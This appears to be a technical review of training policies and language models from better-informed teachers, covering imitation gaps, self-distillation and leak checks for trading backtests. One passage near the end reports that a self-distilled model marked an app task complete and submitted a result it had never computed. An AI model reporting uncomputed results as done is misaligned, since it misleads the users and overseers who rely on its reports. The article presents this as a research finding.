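Suppose the expert presses the correct button 98% of the time and each of the other four 0.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. A clone trained only on the expert's records presses a button at random and receives negative feedback. The probability that this button is correct should fall from 20% to 14%. But the clone has learned that a pressed button is almost always correct. It treats its own random press as the expert's choice, and the probability it implicitly assigns to the button rises to 97%.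 Further negative feedback can't correct this, because each new press counts as evidence of 196 to 1 in favour of the button, while each piece of negative feedback counts for only 1.5 to 1 against it.

Swamy and colleagues call this repetition *latching*. With DAgger, the training data contain the student's own random presses, which are right no more often than chance, so the student learns to ignore them as evidence and rely on the feedback. In simulations lasting 2,000 steps, on-policy students matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. Clones trained on the expert's records also matched the expert at some error rates, but at others they kept pressing the button they had pressed first and were right in only one episode in five.

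On-policy labels work here because the correct button stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. In the earlier example of a trader who kept its first position, they removed the trader's false certainty but did not make it any money. If past prices contain no evidence about the next move, a student that uses its history correctly still predicts that move no better than chance.

### When copying beats reinforcement learning

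Song and colleagues study how well a student can infer a hidden state from imperfect observations. In their theoretical model, the *perturbed Block MDP*, the world is in one of S hidden states at each step. With probability 1 − δ the student receives an observation that identifies the state, and with probability δ it may receive a misleading one.

For example, a sensor might report which of two equally likely states holds and be wrong 10% of the time. If the state never changes, a majority vote is wrong 10% of the time after one reading, 2.8% after three and 0.9% after five. If the state is redrawn at random before each reading, earlier readings don't help identify the current state, and the lowest possible error stays at 10%.

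Song and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the hidden state evolves without randomness, the student's uncertainty about it shrinks exponentially. An ideal student that uses its whole history then loses at most a constant times δ, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no matter how many steps the task has. For a student that uses only its last L observations over H steps, the bound gains another term:

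2H × √S × (8δ)^(L/2)

With 100 steps, four states and δ = 0.01, this term is about 9 for three observations, which guarantees nothing, but 0.0013 for ten.

In some cases with random changes, no student can closely reproduce the teacher's behaviour, even with its full history. The mismatch grows in proportion to δH until it reaches its maximum. Reinforcement learning can still do well in these cases. When the state is redrawn at every step, the task splits into separate one-step decisions, and the student only has to learn which action earns the most on average after each observation.

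Song and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The teachers knew the exact state of the body, while the students saw the last three camera images. Without motor noise, DAgger gave the best final results on all three tasks and reached them faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Plain behavioural cloning was competitive only on the walker. As the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Giving the policies more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

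None of these teachers knew the motor noise in advance. The noise did harm by making the body's current state harder to infer from earlier images. A hindsight expert adds a further difficulty because it uses the random change itself to choose its action.

Song and colleagues also found that students can do better when they copy a teacher trained under slightly different conditions from their own. They trained teachers at five noise levels and students at a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This is probably because a teacher used to noise acts similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses them. A similar effect may explain why Fang and colleagues' students did better with a learned teacher than with exact hindsight labels.

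These findings support copying the teacher when the hidden facts are nearly visible to the student and change predictably. They come from settings with artificial motor noise and don't cover tasks where the student must look for information.

### What the teacher never demonstrates

In the earlier example with N doors, which Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors, the expert never enters the code that opens the safe door. Copying the expert therefore doesn't teach the student that the code is worth finding.

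Another of their examples requires searching in every episode. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only the next cell. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there. The student should pick an end, walk until it can see it, and turn back if the goal isn't there. With ends ten cells away, this takes 19 steps on average. But the expert goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, so the clone chooses each step at random until it can see an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 in total to reach the goal.

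Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with students and teachers that could see different distances. Students were nearly optimal when the teacher saw as far as they did, but much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

A teacher that observes more than the policy can also fail to demonstrate caution. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that learns to drive in fog from recordings made in clear weather. The recorded driver could see far ahead and had no reason to slow down, so the recordings don't show how to drive safely with poor visibility.

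### Switching between imitation and reward

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, copies the teacher only where the student can reproduce its actions, and uses rewards elsewhere. An extra output of the student's network learns by imitation alone. At each situation, ADVISOR compares this output with the teacher's action and sets:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss

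w = e^(−α × distance between the extra output and the teacher)

If the teacher chooses a single definite action in each situation and the usual divergence measures the distance, w is the probability that the extra output gives to that action, raised to the power α. In the example with four doors, the extra output gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three doors without a code. At α = 4, w is then about 0.01, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards. Where the teacher's action is predictable, w is close to 1.

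The table shows average rewards for the first two tasks and success rates for the two navigation tasks, which use realistic 3D buildings.

| Training | Poisoned Doors | A lava-crossing task | Navigate to a point | Find an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Other combinations of the two | −0.17 | 0 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
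| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.8 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR was the only approach that solved the first two tasks, though Weihs and colleagues designed some of their tasks to expose the imitation gap. In the object search, ADVISOR learned much faster than a policy trained on rewards alone, but its final performance was slightly worse.

The method suits problems where the student can infer some hidden facts but not others. Future prices are harder for it because a label can be easy to predict and still lose money. In the example with the rare fall, the extra output gives "long" a probability of 90%. At α = 4, the imitation weight is 0.66 before a rise and 0.0001 before a fall, so almost all the imitation pushes the student towards going long, which is the losing position. Weihs and colleagues also suggest averaging the distance over all situations that look the same to the student, which makes the weight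 0.27 in both cases. The policy that best balances imitation and profit then goes long only 15% of the time and earns 0.77, compared with 1.1 for training on profit alone.

*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a simpler combination that works with any fixed expert, without first training an extra output. But when Mammadov and colleagues tested this method on tasks with large information gaps, its students did worse than students trained on rewards alone. They attribute this to the imitation term, which encourages actions that are wrong for a student with less information.

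Two driving studies also combined imitation with rewards. Grislain and colleagues used 152,808 recorded human driving scenarios to train policies with different limits on what they could see. They compared plain cloning with cloning plus a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which the policy collided or left the road.

| Policy's view | Collisions, cloning | Collisions, with penalty | Off-road, cloning | Off-road, with penalty |
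|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded objects | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Vehicles hidden at random | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

The penalty reduced collisions, but by about as much with the full view as with most of the restricted views. Grislain and colleagues argue that even the full view differs from what a human driver perceives. Another possible explanation is that a collision penalty makes cloned drivers safer whether or not they lack information.

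Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, varied the weight on a privileged teacher in a simple highway simulator. The adaptive method increased the weight when five models disagreed in their predictions of the next observation. With half of the vehicles hidden at each step, the weight fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the models' inputs and their targets, so the models agreed with each other without detecting the danger. The adaptive method scored 89.2, compared with 105.6 for a constant weight and 116.5 for a weight that declined over time. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only three runs, but it suggests that a declining weight, which the trading system of Qin and colleagues also uses, is a sensible baseline for more elaborate schemes.

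### Following an expert through learned values

Walsman and colleagues, who coined the term "Impossibly Good" experts, train two policies besides the teacher. The *follower* copies the teacher as well as it can. The *explorer* maximizes rewards, with a bonus for reaching situations in which the follower would do well. In its standard form, without discounting for delay, the explorer's reward for a step is:

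reward + follower's value after the step − follower's value before the step

Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the follower's value at the start, which the explorer can't change, and its value at the end, which is zero. So the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

The earlier problem with the tiger and the gold shows how this can lead the explorer to information. At the start, the follower opens a door at random and has a value of −45. Once it has heard the tiger, it can learn from the teacher's labels to open the other door, which raises its value to 10. The explorer's reward for listening is −1 + 10 + 45 = 54, while opening a door at random earns an average of 0. The explorer learns to listen even though the teacher never does, as long as a policy has listened in some of the training episodes.

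This helps with hidden facts that an action can reveal, but it helps little with replayed prices, because no action by the trader reveals the next price early. The bonus would do no harm in principle, since the follower's value is an average over possible futures.

### Training the teacher to be imitable

A programmer can also change the teacher so that the student can imitate it successfully. Warrington and colleagues, who gave the frozen lake example, train the teacher and student together. The teacher improves its policy on situations that the student reaches, and the student learns to imitate the improved policy. *Informed POMDP* (2023) describes the aim as constraining the teacher so that imitating it gives the best policy for the student. This method requires a trainable teacher, which rules out a fixed planner such as the one that computes perfect trades.

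In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever its action differs from the student's. They also adjust the teacher's network directly to reduce this difference. To avoid rendering camera images at every step, they train a stand-in for the student that predicts its actions from the teacher's inputs.

In one test, a teacher could distinguish safe cells from lava in a maze, but its student couldn't. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk around the maze, and the student reached the goal in every test. In another, a drone had to avoid pillars using a camera. The teacher knew the pillars' positions, so it could fly sideways or backwards without looking. With the penalty, it learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Its students succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 8% for DAgger and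 38% for the same system without the penalty. Each figure comes from three training runs.

With future prices, the weight on the penalty decides whether this works. Consider again a price that rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 20 with probability 0.1. Suppose the teacher knows the next move and maximizes profit minus a weight times its divergence from the student, while the student copies the teacher's average behaviour. If both keep adjusting until neither changes, the result is:

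| Penalty weight | Student's probability of going long | Student's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | −0.85 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0% | 1.10 |

If the penalty for departing from the student is weak, the teacher can still go long before almost every rise and short before almost every fall, so the student learns how often prices rise or fall but not by how much. If the penalty is strong, the teacher can depart only slightly from the student, and it departs further when more money is at stake. The average of these small departures is then towards the better position.

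Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, build a training method on this principle. It repeats four steps:

1. Collect data with the teacher, which they call the guider.
2. Improve the guider by reinforcement learning.
3. Train the student to copy it.
4. Reset the guider to the student's policy.

In the trading example, suppose the guider and the student both start at a 50% probability of going long. A small improvement might raise the guider's probability to 50.5% before a rise and lower it to 40.1% before a fall, since a fall matters 20 times as much. The guider's average probability is then 49.5%, so the student moves towards going short. Repeating these steps brings the student to the best policy. Li and colleagues prove in general that, under idealized updates, the student's progress matches that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method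 can therefore handle undetermined events as well as hidden facts, although it can't give the student information about either.

In practice, Guided Policy Optimization resets the guider only partly, which lets it stay slightly ahead of the student. In tests on simulated robots with hidden velocities and noisy sensors, and on 15 memory games, the method usually beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and methods with a separately trained teacher. Methods with a separate teacher did well on only two of the robot tasks and got worse quickly as the noise increased. Guided Policy Optimization failed on some difficult memory games because the student's network failed to retain information that the guider was using, and the guider got too far ahead.

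Mammadov and colleagues restrict the information the teacher can use instead of penalizing its actions. Their method, RAIL, pairs the teacher's and student's observations of the same moment. Two encoder networks convert these observations into a common code. Training makes the codes of a pair similar and the codes of different moments distinct, so the code tends to lose information that only the teacher has. The teacher then learns a policy from this code by reinforcement learning, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

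The table shows success rates on three navigation tasks and a score for a running robot.

| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Method of Messikommer and colleagues | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

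In Corners, only the teacher observes which corner of a grid is the goal, so the student has to search. Mammadov and colleagues checked whether another network could recover the goal from the teacher's code. Its accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 25% for chance. They also had to keep the teacher's rewards from changing the encoders. Without this restriction, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

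With future prices, a perfect code would keep only what can already be predicted about them from the past. The teacher would then be an ordinary policy trained on rewards. RAIL can still save time when the teacher's inputs are easier to learn from than camera images, but a student policy for trading already receives prices as numbers. Because almost every training history is unique, the encoders could also memorise which future followed each one. The code would then contain information about the future during training that would be missing in live trading.

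### Privileged information for the value network only

The student can also learn without a teacher's actions. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a value network alongside the policy and discard it before deployment, so its inputs can include privileged information. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) introduced this setup for robots, with a value network that receives the exact state and a policy that receives only images. This setup performed much better than giving both networks images. Students that copied a full-state expert through DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score.

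Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a value network can give the policy a biased training signal if it receives only the hidden state. The signal is unbiased if the network receives both the history and the state, because the policy's future success depends on both.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can also leave, for a reward of 0. It currently starts by listening half the time and opening a random door the other half. After listening, it always opens the safe door. Its value is −18 at the start and 10 after listening. The tiger is behind the same door at both points, so a network whose only input is the state gives them the same value. The agent is at the start twice as often as it has just listened, so this value is (2 × (−18) + 10)/3 = −8.67. Listening has a reward of −1, so it seems to be worth −9.67,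 which is worse than leaving. With the history as an input, the network can give the point after listening a value of 10, and listening is correctly worth 9.

The general argument takes one line. For history h, hidden state s and action a:

average of Q(h, s, a) over the states possible given h = Q(h, a)

Because the policy chooses its action without seeing s, the values on the left give the same average training signal as the value on the right. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that the policy's memory can replace the full history as an input if the value network also receives the state.

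*Informed POMDP* reports that similar biases occur in systems with several agents. It avoids them by using the extra information only in the training objective for the student's memory. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses privileged value estimates to train real robots that must look for information. The robots learn to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on actions estimated to be better than average. A recorded search can therefore get a high weight because of what it led to, even if the search itself earned no reward.

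The argument also covers events that are still undetermined if the hidden state includes the rest of a replayed price record. The value network must then predict what the student will earn with its own later decisions, which differs from a hindsight value. If the seller in the earlier example would accept 100 after waiting, a network given the final price still assigns waiting a value of 100 in both futures.

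This arrangement, like scoring every action on the same record, would probably save little training for a trader choosing between long and short, whose two possible profits are exact opposites. It could save more for someone selling a fixed number of shares, because a rise or fall in the whole day's prices affects every selling schedule in much the same way, and the network can subtract that shared effect.

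## Language models trained by a copy that has seen the answer

A language model is also a policy. It writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its history is the text so far, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a single number is the only feedback on hundreds or thousands of tokens. A teacher can supply a target for every token, but the teacher is normally a larger model. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is instead a copy of the model being trained, and the copy also receives the answer.

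Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the procedure:

1. The student receives a problem and writes a solution.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student from before training, receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's text. It writes nothing, but gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that text.
3. A loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and averages the result.
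4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, and the cycle starts again with a new problem.

The loss at each position uses the earlier formula for a clone's excess loss, with the teacher's token probabilities replacing the expert's frequencies. Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. As in DAgger, the teacher labels situations the student reached on its own.

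Early results were promising. Robert and Qader report that in the paper that introduced the method, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, improved from 36.7% to 43.9% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The higher score was the peak during training, and the final score was 41.1%.

### An answer that follows from the question

Like the hindsight trader, the teacher is given the outcome before the student has to act. The student again learns an average of the teacher's targets, this time over all the solutions consistent with the text so far.

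The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a student model can often find it without help by working through the problem. In the trading example, no amount of thought reveals whether the price will rise or fall. But until the student has done the work, the answer to the mathematics problem is about as unavailable to it as a future price.

The student is therefore closer to the agent that could give up some reward to listen for the tiger, because it can get the information by writing more steps and checking them. Robert and Qader propose a general test based on the robotics research described earlier: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it has at test time. Whether the student can reconstruct a worked solution depends on its ability and on how much it may write before answering.

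### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, use a simple task to prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. The student writes T bits and succeeds if they are all the same. It starts by picking every bit at random. Two of the 2ᵀ possible responses succeed, so its success rate is 2¹⁻ᵀ, or 0.2% for ten bits.

The teacher receives the student's complete response and, at every position, assigns probability 1 to that response's last bit. If the teacher generated a response using this information, it would repeat that bit T times and always succeed.

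Suppose T = 3 and the student has written 0 and then 1. The teacher's target at every position equals the student's last bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after any other beginning. The average target therefore gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, which the student already outputs. The loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69, and the success rate stays at 2¹⁻ᵀ.

Unlike predicting a coin toss, this task is easy without foresight. A student that wrote any first bit and then repeated it would always succeed. Behavioural cloning on the teacher's responses would teach it to do this, because every later bit in those responses equals the first. On-policy labels removed false certainty in the earlier examples, but here they also remove the only useful pattern, which is that later bits repeat the first.

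Feng and colleagues also show when a teacher does help. After each possible next token, the student has some chance of success if it continues as before. A small step towards the teacher's average target improves the student if that target moves probability towards tokens with a higher chance, regardless of how often the teacher itself succeeds.

### How much the answer adds

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained five models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families and varied what the teacher received. In one condition, the teacher received the solution to an unrelated problem. The table shows the average score over eight attempts at each of 120 competition problems, for two limits on the length of the student's text during training. The average before training was 49.6%.

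| Teacher's extra information | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| Unrelated solution | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| Answer only | 45.9% | 44.6% |

The right solution added at most 0.9 percentage points, and at the longer limit it did no better than the solution to a different problem. Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers. Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answers. A larger OLMo model got worse with all three kinds of answers. These runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but if the teacher were passing on the answers, the correct ones should have led to clearly better scores.

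The two modes of the Qwen3 models may explain the gains without useful answers. The model writes long reasoning before it answers in *thinking* mode, but not in *direct* mode. In the original method, the teacher scores in thinking mode while the student writes in direct mode, so the two differ even if neither has the solution.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured this difference separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with several kinds of reference and with none, then tested it in thinking mode. The table shows percentage-point gains over the untrained model on 384 problems like those in training and on three competitions.

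| Teacher's extra information | Similar problems | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Answer to another problem | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Correct answer only | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| Full record of the reasoning | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Training without any reference produced most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training makes it easier for the model to use reasoning abilities it already has. On the similar problems, the gain was 1.30 points larger with the polished solution than without a reference (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this difference is no longer significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. The reference's content still made some difference, since replacing the polished solution with one of the same length for another problem lowered the score by 1.95 points.

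A second model, SmolLM3-3B, benefited more clearly. After 50 training steps, it scored 2.0 points higher when trained with the full reasoning as a reference than when trained without one. But after 100 steps, it was worse than before training, whether or not it was trained with a reference.

One reason to use the method despite these modest gains is that it takes much less GPU time than reinforcement learning. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, 50 steps of self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning reached 37.1% in 114 hours. With the larger Qwen3-8B, self-distillation lowered the score from 64.1% to 60.8%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 63.4%.

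Self-distillation can also fail badly. Li and colleagues applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model that they had first trained on worked solutions. The model's score fell from 34.7% to 2.0%, and only 3.4% of its responses still gave an answer in the required format.

### A teacher with no reason to check

The harm is most consistent when the student trains on its own long reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models this way, giving the teacher full solutions. They tested the models on problems from the AIME (2024 and 2025) and HMMT (2025) math competitions, allowing up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

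| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

A control experiment links the drop in score to the teacher's access to the solutions. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when its teacher, the larger Qwen3-8B, did not have the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had them.

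Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in individual words. A model that reasons at length often writes "wait", "but" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another approach. A teacher with the solution gives these words little probability. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher gave the student's "but" a probability roughly 330,000 times lower than the student did. The student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens after training with the teacher that had the solution, but only to 3.79 after training with the larger teacher that did not.

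The teacher has seen the answer, so it can leave out the checks. When Kaur and colleagues gave it the reference and had it write its own solutions, the solutions were much shorter but still accurate. The trained student's solutions also became shorter, but without the same gain in accuracy. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the student did as well as the untrained model or better, but it lost this advantage when both could write 32,000 tokens or more.

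For the same reason, the expert in the tiger example never listens. Even a teacher that asked for checks would mislead the student if it asked only when they were needed. Suppose a student's first attempt is right 70% of the time, and a check repairs two thirds of its mistakes. Checking every attempt would raise its accuracy to 90%. A teacher with the answer would ask for a check only after a wrong attempt, which is 30% of the time. A student that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones would learn to check 30% of its attempts at random, raising its accuracy to only 76%.

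Kaur and colleagues say they have not established that the lost checks cause the lower scores, and some evidence suggests the explanation is more complicated. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher also discouraged these words in short, direct solutions, where training improved the scores. Removing the training loss on these words changed how often the student used them by less than 1% and did not improve accuracy. But this test used direct solutions, and Kaur and colleagues found the damage in long reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues switched the student to long reasoning during training, its scores also fell instead of rising.

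### Giving the teacher less

If the full solution tells the teacher too much, a shorter hint might work better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had another model turn each solution into three kinds of hint: the name of a method, a general way of looking at the problem, and only the problem's mathematical category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. The table shows average scores on the same three competitions.

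| Teacher's extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General view of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points on the 4B model and 1.6 on the 8B model, but no hint beat it on the smallest model. Tian and colleagues report the best of eight checkpoints for each competition, which inflates all the trained models' scores. Their teacher scores the student's output in thinking mode, while the student writes directly, so a large part of the gain over the untrained models may not depend on the hints.

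Researchers disagree on whether showing the copy only the final answer does more harm than showing it a full solution. Kaur and colleagues found that the answer alone was less harmful, Li and colleagues found that it was more harmful, and Tian and colleagues found almost no difference on the two larger models. These studies also differed in the student's mode and the length of its text. Robert and Qader rank the answer alone as the riskiest kind of information and prefer plans and hints, though they call their ranking only partly supported.

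Other methods still show the teacher the solution but correct its probabilities. Robert and Qader describe one that starts with the probabilities of a teacher that sees only the first half of the reasoning and moves them 60% of the way towards those of a teacher that sees all of it. This reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%. Another method runs a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem, and removes that teacher's influence from the target. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) alters the teacher's internal activity so that the teacher refers to the solution less but still reconsiders its steps.

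### Training the teacher too

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train the teacher and student together. Both are the same network, but only the teacher's prompt contains the extra information. This consists of the actions that a stronger model took on the same task, without its reasoning, which some companies hide. The teacher maximizes:

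reward − β × divergence from the student

The student learns from the teacher's attempts, each weighted by its reward. The penalty keeps the teacher close to behaviour that the student can reproduce, as in the drone experiment of Messikommer and colleagues.

When Qwen3-8B was trained with reinforcement learning alone, it reached 27.5% on planning trips and 23.9% on serving customers of an online shop. Self-distillation combined with rewards reached 37.5% and 27.3%, and joint training with equal weight on teacher and student reached 41.1% and 30.6%. Joint training tended to do worse when the extra information changed the teacher's behaviour a lot at the start.

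In these tasks, the student can often find the information the teacher has. If the stronger model's record contains a customer's order number, for example, the student can look the number up, whereas a trading policy has no way to look up tomorrow's prices.

Feng and colleagues also train their teacher, which receives the reference solution and the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was right, the teacher learns to match the student's probabilities. If it was wrong, the teacher learns by reinforcement to reach the right answer, with a penalty for moving far from the student. Over three runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the average score was 38.6% before training, 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation and 48.4% with this method. The score was 43.4% when the teacher saw the student's attempt but was not trained, and 42.9% when it was trained but did not see the attempt, so the method needs both.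 In a single run on a 4B model, the gain was only 0.8 points.

### Keeping the answer out of the target

Copying a better-informed teacher can do more damage when the model acts through software than when it only writes. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires fetching song recommendations and counting the artists. A model trained by self-distillation copied the teacher's quick two-step approach, but it fetched playlists instead, marked the task complete before counting anything, and submitted a result it had never computed.

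Their alternative, Privileged Self-Practice, uses the extra information only to produce successful attempts. The student tries each task eight times. If too few attempts succeed, another model writes a short instruction, and the student tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards the successful attempts, with the instruction still in the prompt. The student never has to match a teacher that has information the student lacks. The table shows average scores on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, without the instructions in the prompt.

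| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Self-distillation | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Privileged Self-Practice | 16.7 | 27.4 | 32.5 |

Su and colleagues explain the transfer by measuring how much the instruction raised the probability of each action. In 78% of the successful attempts, only one action accounted for a fifth or more of the total effect. The student could have chosen most of the other actions without help, so rewarding them also improves its behaviour when it doesn't have the instruction.

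A trader would gain much less from this. If the instruction contained tomorrow's price, only the trade itself would depend on that price. The student would get better at reading reports and placing orders, but not at choosing between long and short.

### Explanations written after the price has moved

A programmer may want a language model to give its reasons before each trade. Price records contain no reasons, so the programmer could show another model the day's news and the later price, ask it to justify the best trade, and train the first model on those justifications.

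Suppose the price will rise by 1 with probability 0.9 or fall by 20 with probability 0.1, and the news gives no clue which. The writer knows the outcome, so it stresses the good news before a rise and the bad news before a fall. The student sees only the news, so it learns to write an optimistic explanation 90% of the time and a pessimistic one 10% of the time. In the training examples, optimistic explanations always ended in "buy", so the student always buys after writing one. It gives a persuasive argument for every trade, but loses 0.88 on average, the same as the sampling clone.

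The loss on the final decision would be close to zero because the explanation already reveals the decision. The student instead guesses in the opening sentences, when it chooses which news to stress. Its certainty about the final decision is false, like that of the trader that copied its own first position.

Hiding the outcome from the writer does not solve the problem if the programmer keeps only the explanations whose trades made money. Suppose the writer recommends buying and shorting equally often. In 45 of 100 explanations, it recommends buying and the price then rises. In another 5, it recommends shorting and the price then falls. The programmer keeps these 50, and 90% of them are for buying, the same share as in the hindsight expert's labels. The same filter is much safer in mathematics, where an answer that is correct once is correct every time the question is asked.

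If the student always picked the recommendation with the larger total weight, weighting each kept explanation by its profit would correct the choice, as it did for the hindsight labels. But the explanations would be no more accurate, because the news still contains no evidence of which move is coming.

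## Testing a trading policy trained on hindsight labels

A policy trained on hindsight labels can do well in a backtest without being able to predict anything. Future prices may have leaked into its inputs, or the tester may have picked the luckiest of many variants. Checking for leaks first makes sense because a leak makes every later result meaningless.

### Training on prices that nobody can predict

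The first check replaces the real prices with a simulated random walk and removes fees, which can hide a small leak. Everything else stays the same, including the code that computes the labels, scales the inputs, trains the policy and simulates its trades. No policy without foresight can make a profit on a random walk on average, so a profit beyond sampling error means that future data has reached the policy or that the simulation calculates profits wrongly.

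This check is much more sensitive than a test on real prices because simulating many days is easy. If a policy always holds one unit and daily volatility is 1%, the standard error of its average daily profit over 10,000 simulated days is 0.01%. A leak that adds 0.05% a day would then put the average five standard errors above zero, compared with less than one over a year of real prices.

Even rescaling the inputs can leak future prices to the policy. In the earlier example with eight coin-toss paths, suppose a programmer subtracts the day's average price from every price before the policy receives it. A policy that goes long below the average, goes short above it and otherwise stays out then earns 1.75 a day, nearly as much as the prophetic expert's 2. On the path 100, 101, 100, 101, for example, the average is 100.5 and the policy gains 1 on every move. If the programmer instead subtracts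 the average of the prices so far, the profit falls to zero. A similar leak gave the linear model of Zhang and colleagues no advantage, probably because the long-run averages of inputs such as recent returns reveal little about the next move.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) describes a broader version of this check. It runs the complete workflow on five kinds of simulated market and rejects the workflow if its result in any of them is more extreme than chance would explain. In two of the markets, volatility changes over time but the direction of prices stays unpredictable. Another imitates how recorded prices bounce between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive. Suppose a share's true price stays at 100, and each trade is recorded at 99.95 or 100.05. A policy that buys at 99.95 and sells at 100.05 seems to earn 0.10, but a real trader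 usually pays the higher price and receives the lower one, and so loses 0.10.

A second leak test uses the real record and applies Fonseca's condition that later prices must not affect earlier decisions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replaced every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and checked that the agent's inputs up to that day stayed identical. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. The agents traded only every fifth day, and in the 2026 runs none of the chosen days was a trading day, so the check missed three of the four kinds. After Wang moved the chosen days to trading days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

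### Labels that depend on test prices

Hindsight labels can also leak information from the test period into the training data. Suppose training data ends and test data begins at noon on Wednesday, and each label records whether a cryptocurrency's price is higher 24 hours later. The label for 11:30 on Wednesday then depends on the price at 11:30 on Thursday, which is in the test period.

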